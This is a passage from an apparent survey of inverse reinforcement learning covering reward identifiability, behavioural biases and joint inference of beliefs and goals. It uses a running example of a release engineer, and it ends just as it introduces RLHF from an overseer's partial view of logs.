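Machine-learning researchers often derive the softmax choice rule by assuming that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for the randomness of her own policy. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about that randomness. Assuming instead that she has reasons the data don't record gives the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the fit to the data whether an unusual approval had an unrecorded reason or was random.

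The economists' version also assumes that the hidden part is drawn independently at every step. An engineer who holds back every version during the holiday sales breaks this assumption, because the sales last for weeks. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say economists make it to keep the computation manageable.

### Using a goal in a new situation

A planner can apply an inferred reward to situations that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a road network has $S$ segments and $A$ possible turns at the end of each. A table of copied choices needs an entry for each segment, turn and destination, which is about $S^2A$ entries. A table of rewards needs only $SA$ entries, because a standard route-finding algorithm can use the same rewards for any destination.

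*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied this idea to a network with 200 million states, training on about 110 million recorded trips. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the one the driver took rose from 42.8% with the baseline to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The researchers also report a 24% gain for mopeds and scooters, which appears to come from nine test cities, since they had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

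The researchers describe these as gains in route quality, but an exact match shows only that the model's route was the one the driver took. The drivers were also using the app's navigation, so its earlier suggestions may have influenced the routes they took.

The choice of reward family mattered more than the choice among the better behavioural models. In the nine cities, three probabilistic models each matched about 45% of driving trips with a simple linear reward and about 50% with the largest family, which had an adjustable number for every road segment. Within each family, the three models differed by less than half a percentage point.

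Those adjustable numbers can reflect things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a good route as private because of a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers went through it, and the model learned a large bonus for that segment. This improved the recommendations, but the drivers presumably didn't especially like that piece of road. They knew the gate was open, which the map did not show. If the owner started locking the gate, the bonus would still steer cars towards it.

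### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data, many rewards can fit the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always set $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which reproduces the observed policy perfectly. This reward only restates the observed policy, so there is no reason to trust it in a new situation.

A less obvious family of alternatives comes from *reward shaping*. For any function $h$ of the state, the reward

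$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$. Here $p$ describes how actions change the state, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to this one's. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, and $h$ is 5 on a certain bridge and 0 everywhere else. A driver then gains 5 for the turn onto the bridge and loses 5 for leaving it, so her choice of route does not change. If the city redirects that turn into a tunnel, the 5 points stay attached to the turn and nothing takes them away again. The model now predicts that drivers will make detours to collect them.

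Economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, as in the release example, where the value of holding was assumed to be 0. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption still fits the data perfectly and may give wrong predictions elsewhere. They also cite a proof that watching somebody in two environments that work differently enough can identify her rewards up to a constant, provided the analyst knows how she turns rewards into actions.

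### Opposite goals, same actions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the case where the analyst must infer a person's biases as well as her goals. They describe the person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and so includes all her biases. The analyst can observe only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the analyst already knows all of $\pi$ and exactly how the environment works.

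Suppose three engineers all hold back any version that fails the refund test and approve the rest. The first wants refunds to work and chooses the best action. The second wants refunds to fail, but always chooses the action that is worst by her own standards. The third has no goals and follows the rule. Watching them for longer would not show which is which, because they act the same way in every situation.

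The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result on corrupted rewards to bound *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy a machine adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible.

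Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and show that three unhelpful pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
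- the same pair with the planner and the reward both reversed.

A planner and reward that produce $\pi$ together form a program for $\pi$, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each of the three pairs above adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so each is close to the minimum length. Reversing the intended pair also takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to conclude that the engineer wants refunds to work rather than fail.

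The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one that can express these operations briefly. A language could represent the intended pair as a single character, but only if its designer already knew that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as program length would not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs, but they expect it would still allow other bad pairs that divide the complexity more evenly.

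They conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the unhelpful ones, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify all such details, along with which behaviour counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers. If human behaviour really does come from something like goals and planning, the shortest program for $\pi$ may already contain the intended pair. Even then, the intended pair would only tie with the unhelpful ones, which would still be just a few lines longer.

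### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The tests in the previous section relied on such assumptions, for example that the doctors chose nearly optimally.

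The way a person reaches a decision might also help us infer their goals. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. These goals are opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program with labelled variables, we might be able to tell from the code whether she used the odds or Bob's manner, but nobody has such labels for a human brain. In practice we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, and assume that she acts sensibly then.

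### Learning the overseer's biases

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make behavioural models more realistic: adding known details by hand or learning the model from data. Adding the wrong detail can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, but an analyst who assumes that she overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing at night. A machine trying to help her might then delete the draft so that she can write it again.

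Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the analyst knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal, and they tried each. When they assumed the person was close to optimal, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to the data.

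The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the twelve types also acted with random noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner obtained using the inferred reward function, averaged over all the types.

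| Treatment of the demonstrator's planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned together with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. Without the near-optimal start, the network found a planner and reward that together matched the actions, but the reward was almost worthless. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, this version predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Good predictions in new layouts are therefore not enough to show that an inferred reward is right.

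A drawback of learning the planner was that the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. An exact method that assumed near-optimal behavior did better than both successful learned planners on all six types without noise, five of which were biased, but much worse on most of the noisy types. Shah and colleagues conclude that systems will need to combine data with knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. They had no data from real people, whose biases may differ more between tasks than their method allows.

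Biased behaviour can also be informative if the analyst knows the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so her action does not show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person risks heading for the larger one.

### Small errors in the behavioural model

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

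The pessimistic result applies to actions that vary continuously, like a steering angle. For any dataset and any assumed model, a person's behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model while her true reward is far from the inferred one. Such a person would differ from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

The optimistic result limits the average error:

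$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

$\theta^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real policy $\pi^*$ is from the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states she visits. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood curves as the reward changes. If the average divergence is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 when $c = 1$ and at most 4 when $c = 0.01$.

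The result requires the likelihood to have a single smooth peak, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, but report that it holds for many natural biases. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including tests with human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

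Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems do not have, and that it measures the distance between rewards badly. Suppose one reward function gives 0.01 for working refunds and another gives −0.01. The numbers are close, but machines that maximise them will do opposite things. Skalse and Abate therefore remove differences that cannot affect how a reward ranks policies, rescale each reward to the same size, and measure the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, and the two refund rewards are at distance 1.

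They find that, by this measure, very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, if the engineer approves 50.5% of the time, the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ implies that approval is worth 0.02 more to her than holding. If she approves 49.5% of the time, it implies the reverse. A small unmodelled habit could easily shift her approval rate by that one percentage point and so reverse the inferred goal. The error does her little harm if she really is almost indifferent, but a near-even split could also come from someone who cares a lot and chooses unreliably.

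The two papers conflict less than their conclusions seem to. Hong and colleagues show that inference can be stable when the data determine the reward well, while Skalse and Abate show that little guarantees this stability in general. An analyst who wants to rely on Hong and colleagues' result has to check that her problem meets its conditions.

### Sets of rewards from imperfect demonstrators

Another approach avoids choosing a detailed behavioural model. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask only for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. They then keep every reward function that is consistent with all the limits. If $d^k$ records how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, and $\epsilon^k$ is her limit, a reward $r$ stays in the set when

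$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d^k \;\le\; \epsilon^k .$$

The maximum is over everything a person could do in that environment. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale.

Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set of remaining rewards or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards will be nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the demonstrators' limits are small. They also prove that no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal if together they cover enough situations and their limits are tight enough to exclude the wrong rewards. By contrast, maximum-likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which the error of one such method, and of another based on ranking the demonstrators, stays fixed while the new method's error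 becomes arbitrarily small.

The limits play the same role as the earlier normative assumptions, and someone has to choose them. The guarantees hold only if the limits are loose enough to keep the true reward in the set. Suppose that for the 1,000 versions with broken refunds, holding is worth $h$ and approving is worth $1-h$. The engineer held 95% of them. If the true value of $h$ is 1, she fell short by 0.05. A limit of 0.05 keeps all values of $h$ from about 0.47 to 1, including the true one. If a company trusts her more and sets the limit at 0.01, it keeps only values from about 0.49 to 0.6. It would conclude that she hardly minds broken refunds, because it overestimated how much she could see.

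Both ranges include $h = 0.5$, where she has no preference. A reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal, so no limit can exclude it. Kim and colleagues therefore need additional criteria to avoid selecting it.

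## Inferring beliefs together with goals

The engineer's decision to approve the version with broken refunds depended on both what she wanted and what she believed. IRL usually fixes the beliefs and infers the goals. The alternative is to treat both as unknown and assign a probability to every combination.

As before, $s$ is the state, $o$ the engineer's observation and $a$ her action. Let $b$ be the belief she formed and $g$ her goal. The state affects what she observes, the observation affects her belief, and the belief and the goal together produce the action. If the analyst knows the state and the action, Bayes' rule gives

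$$P(g, b \mid s, a) \propto P(g) \sum_o P(o \mid s)\, P(b \mid o)\, P(a \mid b, g).$$

The last term contains her belief rather than the state. Standard IRL is the special case in which she sees everything and always believes the truth.

### One approval

Suppose the engineer wants either speed or safety, and the analyst initially considers the two equally likely. If she wants speed, she approves with probability 0.9 whatever she believes about the refund test. If she wants safety, she approves with probability 0.9 when she believes the test passed and 0.1 when she believes it failed. The analyst sees her approve after the test has failed.

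An analyst who assumes that she knew about the failure calculates

$$P(\text{speed} \mid \text{approve}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.90.$$

Now suppose the result was off her screen, and she believed "passed" with probability 0.95. An engineer who wants safety then approves with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$, so

$$P(\text{speed} \mid \text{approve}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.86} \approx 0.51.$$

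The analyst learns almost nothing about the overseer's goal from her approval, and slightly more about her belief, since the probability that she thought the test had passed rises from 95% to 97%.

Let $q$ be the probability that she believed "passed". The probability of speed is $0.9/(1 + 0.8q)$, which falls from 0.90 at $q = 0$ to 0.64 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.50 at $q = 1$. The analyst has to get $q$ from a source other than the click.

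The dataset has 50 approvals of this kind, so the analyst also has to decide whether the evenings are independent. If the engineer has an independent 5% chance each evening of hearing about the failure, each approval multiplies the odds of speed by $0.9/0.86$, and 50 of them raise its probability to 0.91. But the 5% might instead be the analyst's doubt about one permanent fact, such as whether the page can show refund results at all. In that case, 50 approvals leave the probability at 0.51.

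### Seeing, updating and planning

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built the best-known version of the joint model, which they call Bayesian theory of mind. It adds the belief $b_0$ that the person held before looking, and it can treat the state as unknown too:

$$P(b_0, b_1, g, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, g)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(b_0, g, s).$$

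The first three terms on the right describe how the person plans, how she updates her belief and what she sees. An analyst has to choose a model for each.

Baker and colleagues assume that a person notices everything in their line of sight. That is reasonable for someone walking across a car park, but it may be wrong for someone reading a crowded screen, since radiologists have looked straight at a gorilla in a scan without noticing it. A safer observation model gives each row of the release page its own probability of being noticed.

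They use Bayes' rule to model how she updates her beliefs. A simpler option is to assume that people keep believing whatever they last saw. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds this assumption into a system that tracks people and objects on video. In one recording, a person leaves a red cup in a room, and somebody else later carries it to another room. The system follows the cup and infers that the first person still thinks it is where she left it. It doesn't need a model of her goals, because it infers her beliefs from what she saw rather than from what she did. If the engineer read the full log at six o'clock and the refund test first failed at seven, the same assumption implies that she still believes the test passes.

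Baker and colleagues model her planning with the Boltzmann formula, using the return she *expects* given her belief and a small penalty for every step she takes.

A mistake in any of these models ends up in the inferred goal.

### Going to look

In the main example from Baker and colleagues, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese or Mexican), but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food.

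People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, even though that truck never appears. A model that assumes he knew where the trucks were cannot reach this conclusion and has to treat the detour as a random error, because a student who wanted Korean food and knew what was behind the building would have gone straight to the Korean truck.

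Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 73 animated scenarios of this kind and asked them to rate what the student wanted and what he had believed at the start. They compared the ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. In one simpler model the student knew everything, and in another walking took him no effort. The third left out the student's mental states and predicted the ratings from the direction of movement, using ten weights fitted to the data. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the ratings. Its last column comes from a second experiment.

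| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Assuming full knowledge also worsened the predictions about desires. The movement model did about as well as the full model on beliefs, although its predictions fell into two clusters and missed most of the finer differences.

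In the second experiment, people could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of a man who could. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scenario he sees the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then returns north to eat. B must be in the north, because he would have checked the east before settling for C. A must be in the west and closed, because otherwise he would have gone on to check the east. Most people inferred this, as did the model. Similarly, if a careful engineer holds back a version that passed every recorded test, a company could infer that she has probably seen a problem missing from the record.

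These correlations measure agreement between the model and human observers. The animated student had no beliefs or desires, so the experiments cannot show that either the model or the observers would be right about a real student. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the behaviour did not fit a rational agent, which an analyst with real data could not do.

The engineer can go and look as well, by opening the full log. Keep the values from the previous section, 1 for an on-time release and $-w$ for broken refunds, and suppose that opening the log costs her 0.2. If she thinks the refund test failed with probability $p$, approving without looking is worth $1 - pw$. Opening the log and holding the version if the test failed is worth $(1-p) - 0.2$. If $w$ is greater than 1, looking pays when

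$$p\,(w - 1) > 0.2.$$

For $w = 4$, that means any doubt above about 7%. If she approves without opening the log, that suggests she was at least about 93% sure, or that she did not much mind being wrong. A company that records who opens the log gets this evidence without asking her.

### False beliefs and temptation

A person who acts against her own interests may be misinformed or weak-willed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, include both explanations in one model. They describe a person by what she values, what she believes, how noisily she chooses and how steeply she discounts the future. A reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k = 1$ and one-day steps, she takes \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 is worth only \$55 to her today. She prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days,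 but on day 30 she switches to the \$100. Only some of the simulated people foresee such reversals and plan around them.

The analyst knows the map and which restaurants are open, and infers everything else. Suppose someone takes the long way to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knew it would tempt her, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the noodle shop was closed. If she was confident it was open, her path is most likely when she loves noodles. If she knew it was closed, her path is equally likely whether she loves noodles or hates them. What the analyst can learn about her tastes therefore depends on what she believed.

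Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of two such walks in their own words. The model's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched theirs, and in both walks false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. In another test, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking a long detour around the doughnut shop to reach the café. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. The full model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so people may have been evenly split, and the result only weakly supports the conclusion that she prefers the café. It does suggest that people don't simply count visits.

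Here too the standard was human opinion, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better one as a priority for further work.

### When the goal is known

An analyst who already knows what a person wants can infer what that person believes from their mistakes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this approach to infer beliefs about *dynamics*, meaning how actions change the world. The engineer had a false belief about dynamics if she thought the system skips a test only when the new version cannot affect it.

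The method takes the reward $R_i$ of each task $i$ as given, along with the real dynamics. It looks for a single set of believed dynamics, $T_\phi(s' \mid s, a)$, that makes the person's actions sensible in every task. For each task, the value of an action has to satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_\phi}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_i(s,a),$$

and the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the recorded actions likely, with a penalty wherever the first equation fails to hold. The expectation runs over what she *thinks* will happen. Fitting $T_\phi$ to what did happen would only recover the real dynamics.

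One task is not enough to infer a person's believed dynamics, meaning what they think each action does. If someone steers towards a single target and misses, the best-fitting explanation may be that they believe every key leads straight to the target. That explanation fails when there are several targets, because they must believe the same key leads to the same place whichever target they are aiming for. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the believed dynamics to outcomes that some real action could produce. In simulations, more tasks made the estimates more accurate, but the restriction helped mainly when the simulated person was wrong in the same way everywhere.

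They then tested the order of inference on a simulated person who had the keys mixed up. Standard IRL, which assumed that she understood the keys, failed to learn her reward. A method that estimated reward and beliefs together did better than chance. A third method, which first learned her beliefs from tasks with known rewards and then inferred her reward on new tasks, did much better than either. This method can in principle run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues say the beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

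Their user study used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the 12 participants played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. Each of the nine landing sites served as a separate task. The unassisted players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. By the method's estimate, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. To assist a player, the software calculated where each key press would have taken the craft in that slower game, then fired whichever thrusters would bring the real craft closest to that result.

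With assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The craft also flew 30% more slowly on average.

The success of the assistance does not prove that the players believed the game was slow. People who understood the physics perfectly but reacted late would play much the same way, and a slower craft would help them too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too much work. The difference hardly matters for helping somebody land. It matters more to a company that wants to know whether the engineer misunderstands skipped tests or is too busy to think about them, because training would help with a misunderstanding, while fewer releases would help an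 engineer who is too busy.

A known goal can also reveal what somebody notices. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, cite work by Felix Schmitt and others, *I see what you see*, which takes the reward as given and infers a model of the person's senses. The release case shows the idea. Suppose the company knows that the engineer wants safety, and 100 versions had a refund failure on row 40 of the page. She holds 34 of them. If she notices row 40 with probability $n$ and otherwise assumes that the test passed, the earlier figures give

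$$0.9\,n + 0.1\,(1-n) = 0.34,$$

so $n = 0.3$. She notices about three in ten. But if the company is wrong about her goal, the same 34 holds could come from someone who reads every row and doesn't much mind broken refunds.

### When neither is known

To the engineer, approving without looking is worth $1 - pw$, which depends on her doubt $p$ and the loss $w$ only through their product. If she is certain that refunds are broken and puts the loss at 2, she behaves exactly as she would if she thought there was a 10% chance and put the loss at 20. Observing more evenings of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the product but does not separate $p$ from $w$. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is more general, but this ambiguity remains even when the analyst knows exactly how she plans.

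Wu and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in a simulated foraging task. An animal moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random, and coloured lights give ambiguous hints about whether a box is full. Walking and pressing the button that opens a box both reduce the animal's reward. The animal knows how the task works but may be wrong about the numbers, such as how often food appears. The analyst sees the lights and the animal's actions, and infers both the numbers the animal believes and how much each action reduces its reward.

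The method alternates between two steps. It uses the current guess at the numbers to estimate the animal's belief about each box at every moment, then adjusts the numbers to make the actions more likely given those beliefs. Wu and colleagues tried it on 5,000 time steps from an artificial animal whose mistakes they had chosen.

The estimates were close to the true values, and the inferred beliefs followed the true ones well. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and last longer than the original animal did, but it was also more averse to pressing the button. These errors offset each other, so the two animals opened boxes and moved around at similar rates. Wu and colleagues expect more data to shrink the errors. Their animal was artificial and followed the assumed model exactly, so this is about the best case for the method.

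Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same trade-off between a truly high reward and falsely optimistic beliefs. Their remedy is a prior on how well the expert understands the world. They choose the reward and the believed dynamics $\hat P$ to maximise the average, over the data, of

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat P(s' \mid s, a).$$

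The first term rewards an explanation that makes the expert's actions likely. The second rewards believed dynamics that predict what really happened next, so a large $\lambda$ amounts to assuming that the expert's beliefs about the dynamics were accurate.

They tested this on a five-by-five grid where an expert walks to the top right corner, which has all the reward. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the inferred reward put only 39% of its weight on the corner and the two squares beside it, and the believed dynamics allowed impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. With $\lambda = 0.5$, those three squares had 91% of the weight and the impossible moves were much rarer. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 barely changed the inferred reward.

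A large $\lambda$ also makes the learned policy cautious. The believed dynamics must match the data where data exist, but elsewhere the method makes them as unfavourable to the learner as possible, so the learner stays near what the expert did. On nine standard tests with simulated robots, each with ten expert demonstrations, the two versions of the method beat the alternatives in six and came close in two more.

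The expert on the grid understood it, so a prior that favored accurate beliefs was bound to help. Using a large $\lambda$ for the engineer would mean assuming she lacks the false belief that the analyst is looking for, and attributing her approvals to her goals instead. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

It is sometimes possible to measure the two factors separately. Suppose that on evenings when the page plainly shows a refund failure, so that $p = 1$, the engineer holds 95% of versions. As in the previous section, that means $w \approx 3.9$ if $\beta = 1$. On other evenings the page shows a grey mark for a skipped test, and she holds 40%. That gives $pw \approx 0.6$, so she takes a grey mark to mean about a 15% chance of broken refunds. This works only if she cares equally about refunds on both kinds of evening and the analyst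 is right about the first kind. (Experiments that set what people know, which a later section covers, avoid relying on the second assumption.)

The engineer's reaction afterwards may help too. In all their experiments, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, found that people could infer what someone wanted from her emotional reactions. When she had only watched the outcome and not caused it, how well they inferred her beliefs depended on whether they saw her react to the expected outcome as well as the actual one. If the engineer is horrified the next morning, she probably wanted refunds to work, but it is harder to tell from her face whether she had suspected a problem.

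### The cost of computing with beliefs

The release calculation can be done by hand because it has one decision, two goals and two beliefs. A fuller model quickly becomes much larger. Twenty tests that can each pass or fail have about a million possible states, and a belief assigns a probability to each. If the engineer can open logs or rerun tests before deciding, she has to plan for what she might find out, and the analyst has to solve that planning problem again for every combination of goal and starting belief he considers.

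Researchers call this kind of planning problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Baker and colleagues note that solving one exactly is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states. Their own experiments were far smaller. The second had 24 possible worlds, which combined six arrangements of the carts with the possible closures. Wu and colleagues divided each belief about a box into a limited number of levels, on the reasonable assumption that an animal is unlikely to distinguish 70% confidence from 80%. For continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues limited the believed dynamics to at most seven unknown numbers.

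Doing the planning beforehand can also save time. Wei and colleagues describe a later version of inverse rational control by Minhae Kwon and others (2020). It first trains one policy on many environments with different settings, then uses that policy to find the settings that best explain a person's behaviour. But Wei and colleagues point out that the analyst must know the range of environments in advance.

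Baker and colleagues suggest that people may also take a shortcut by guessing someone's beliefs, using them to infer her desires, and then correcting the beliefs. An analyst could do the same, but with a trade-off like $pw$ the result may depend on the first guess, so it would be wise to start from several.

### Overseers who learn

All of this assumes the engineer's understanding stays the same throughout the dataset. Suppose a refund outage in March teaches her that skipped tests show up as green. She approved versions with hidden failures before the outage, but afterwards she opens the log and holds such versions. Her behavior looks inconsistent under a model that assumes her belief is fixed.

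A model that allows for learning gets strong evidence from the change. Take one approval before the outage, with the earlier 0.95 probability that she believed "passed", and one hold after it, when she knew about the failure. The odds of speed against safety are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.86 \times 0.9} \approx 0.12,$$

which puts speed at about 0.10. The approval alone left it at 0.51. An engineer who only wanted speed would have had no reason to change.

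Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, infer how people learn from demonstrations recorded while they are still learning. They write $\theta^t$ for the person's understanding at time $t$ and let it change with everything she has seen and done:

$$\theta^{t+1} = f_\phi\big(\theta^0,\, x^{0:t+1},\, u^{0:t}\big).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world and $u$ is her actions. The method looks for the starting point $\theta^0$ and the learning rule $f_\phi$ that make the recorded actions most likely, assuming each action was close to the best one given her understanding at the time. The learning rule is a neural network, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether people update by Bayes' rule, make small corrections or ignore small surprises.

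Exact inference is intractable because the person's understanding changes at every step, and each change creates a new planning problem. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the world responds linearly to actions and that rewards are quadratic, so a standard formula gives the best action directly. Many problems don't fit these assumptions, probably including yes-or-no release decisions.

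They first tested the method on simulated people who were learning to control a lander or a robot arm. Some adjusted their understanding after every observation, and others only after a large enough surprise. The estimates of what the simulated people understood improved as the fit to their actions improved.

To model real people, the researchers recorded 12 volunteers learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures and fitted a learning rule to the data. They then programmed the arm to drift to one side and asked ten other people to steer it, sometimes alone and sometimes with a robot that used the learning rule to teach them. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first to make it easier to notice. People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them. This shows that the learning rule was useful, but not that it described the volunteers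 correctly, because nobody could measure what they understood.

The same equations can describe a person whose goals change. In some of the simulations, $\theta$ stood for what the person wanted, and the robot influenced that. This flexibility makes the engineer's behavior harder to interpret. The outage in March may have taught her that green can hide a failure, or she may have known that all along and started to care about refunds when customers complained. Both explanations predict approvals before March and holds afterwards. The evenings when the page showed a refund failure would help tell them apart, since any holds on those evenings before March suggest that she already cared about refunds.

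## Interpreting judgments made from a partial view

The engineer can also judge the work of an AI. Suppose her company is training an assistant to install software on its servers. The assistant attempts the same job twice, and she reads both logs and picks the better attempt. After thousands of comparisons, the company fits a return function to her choices and trains the assistant to maximise it. Developers commonly use this procedure, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), to train chatbots.

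The assistant has access to everything that happens on the server, while the engineer sees only the log. In the model of Lang and colleagues, introduced in the first section, she compares logs by the return she expects from each. Let $\tau$ be the full course of events in one attempt, $o$ the log it produces, and $B(\tau \mid o)$ the probability she gives to $\tau$ after reading the log. Her expected return is

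$$\hat G(o) = \sum_\tau B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau).$$

### What ordinary training maximises

With enough comparisons, the company learns how often she prefers each log to each of the others. For two options, the Boltzmann formula depends only on the difference between their expected returns. If the company knows $\beta$, it can therefore work out $\hat G$ for every log, up to a constant that does not affect any choice.

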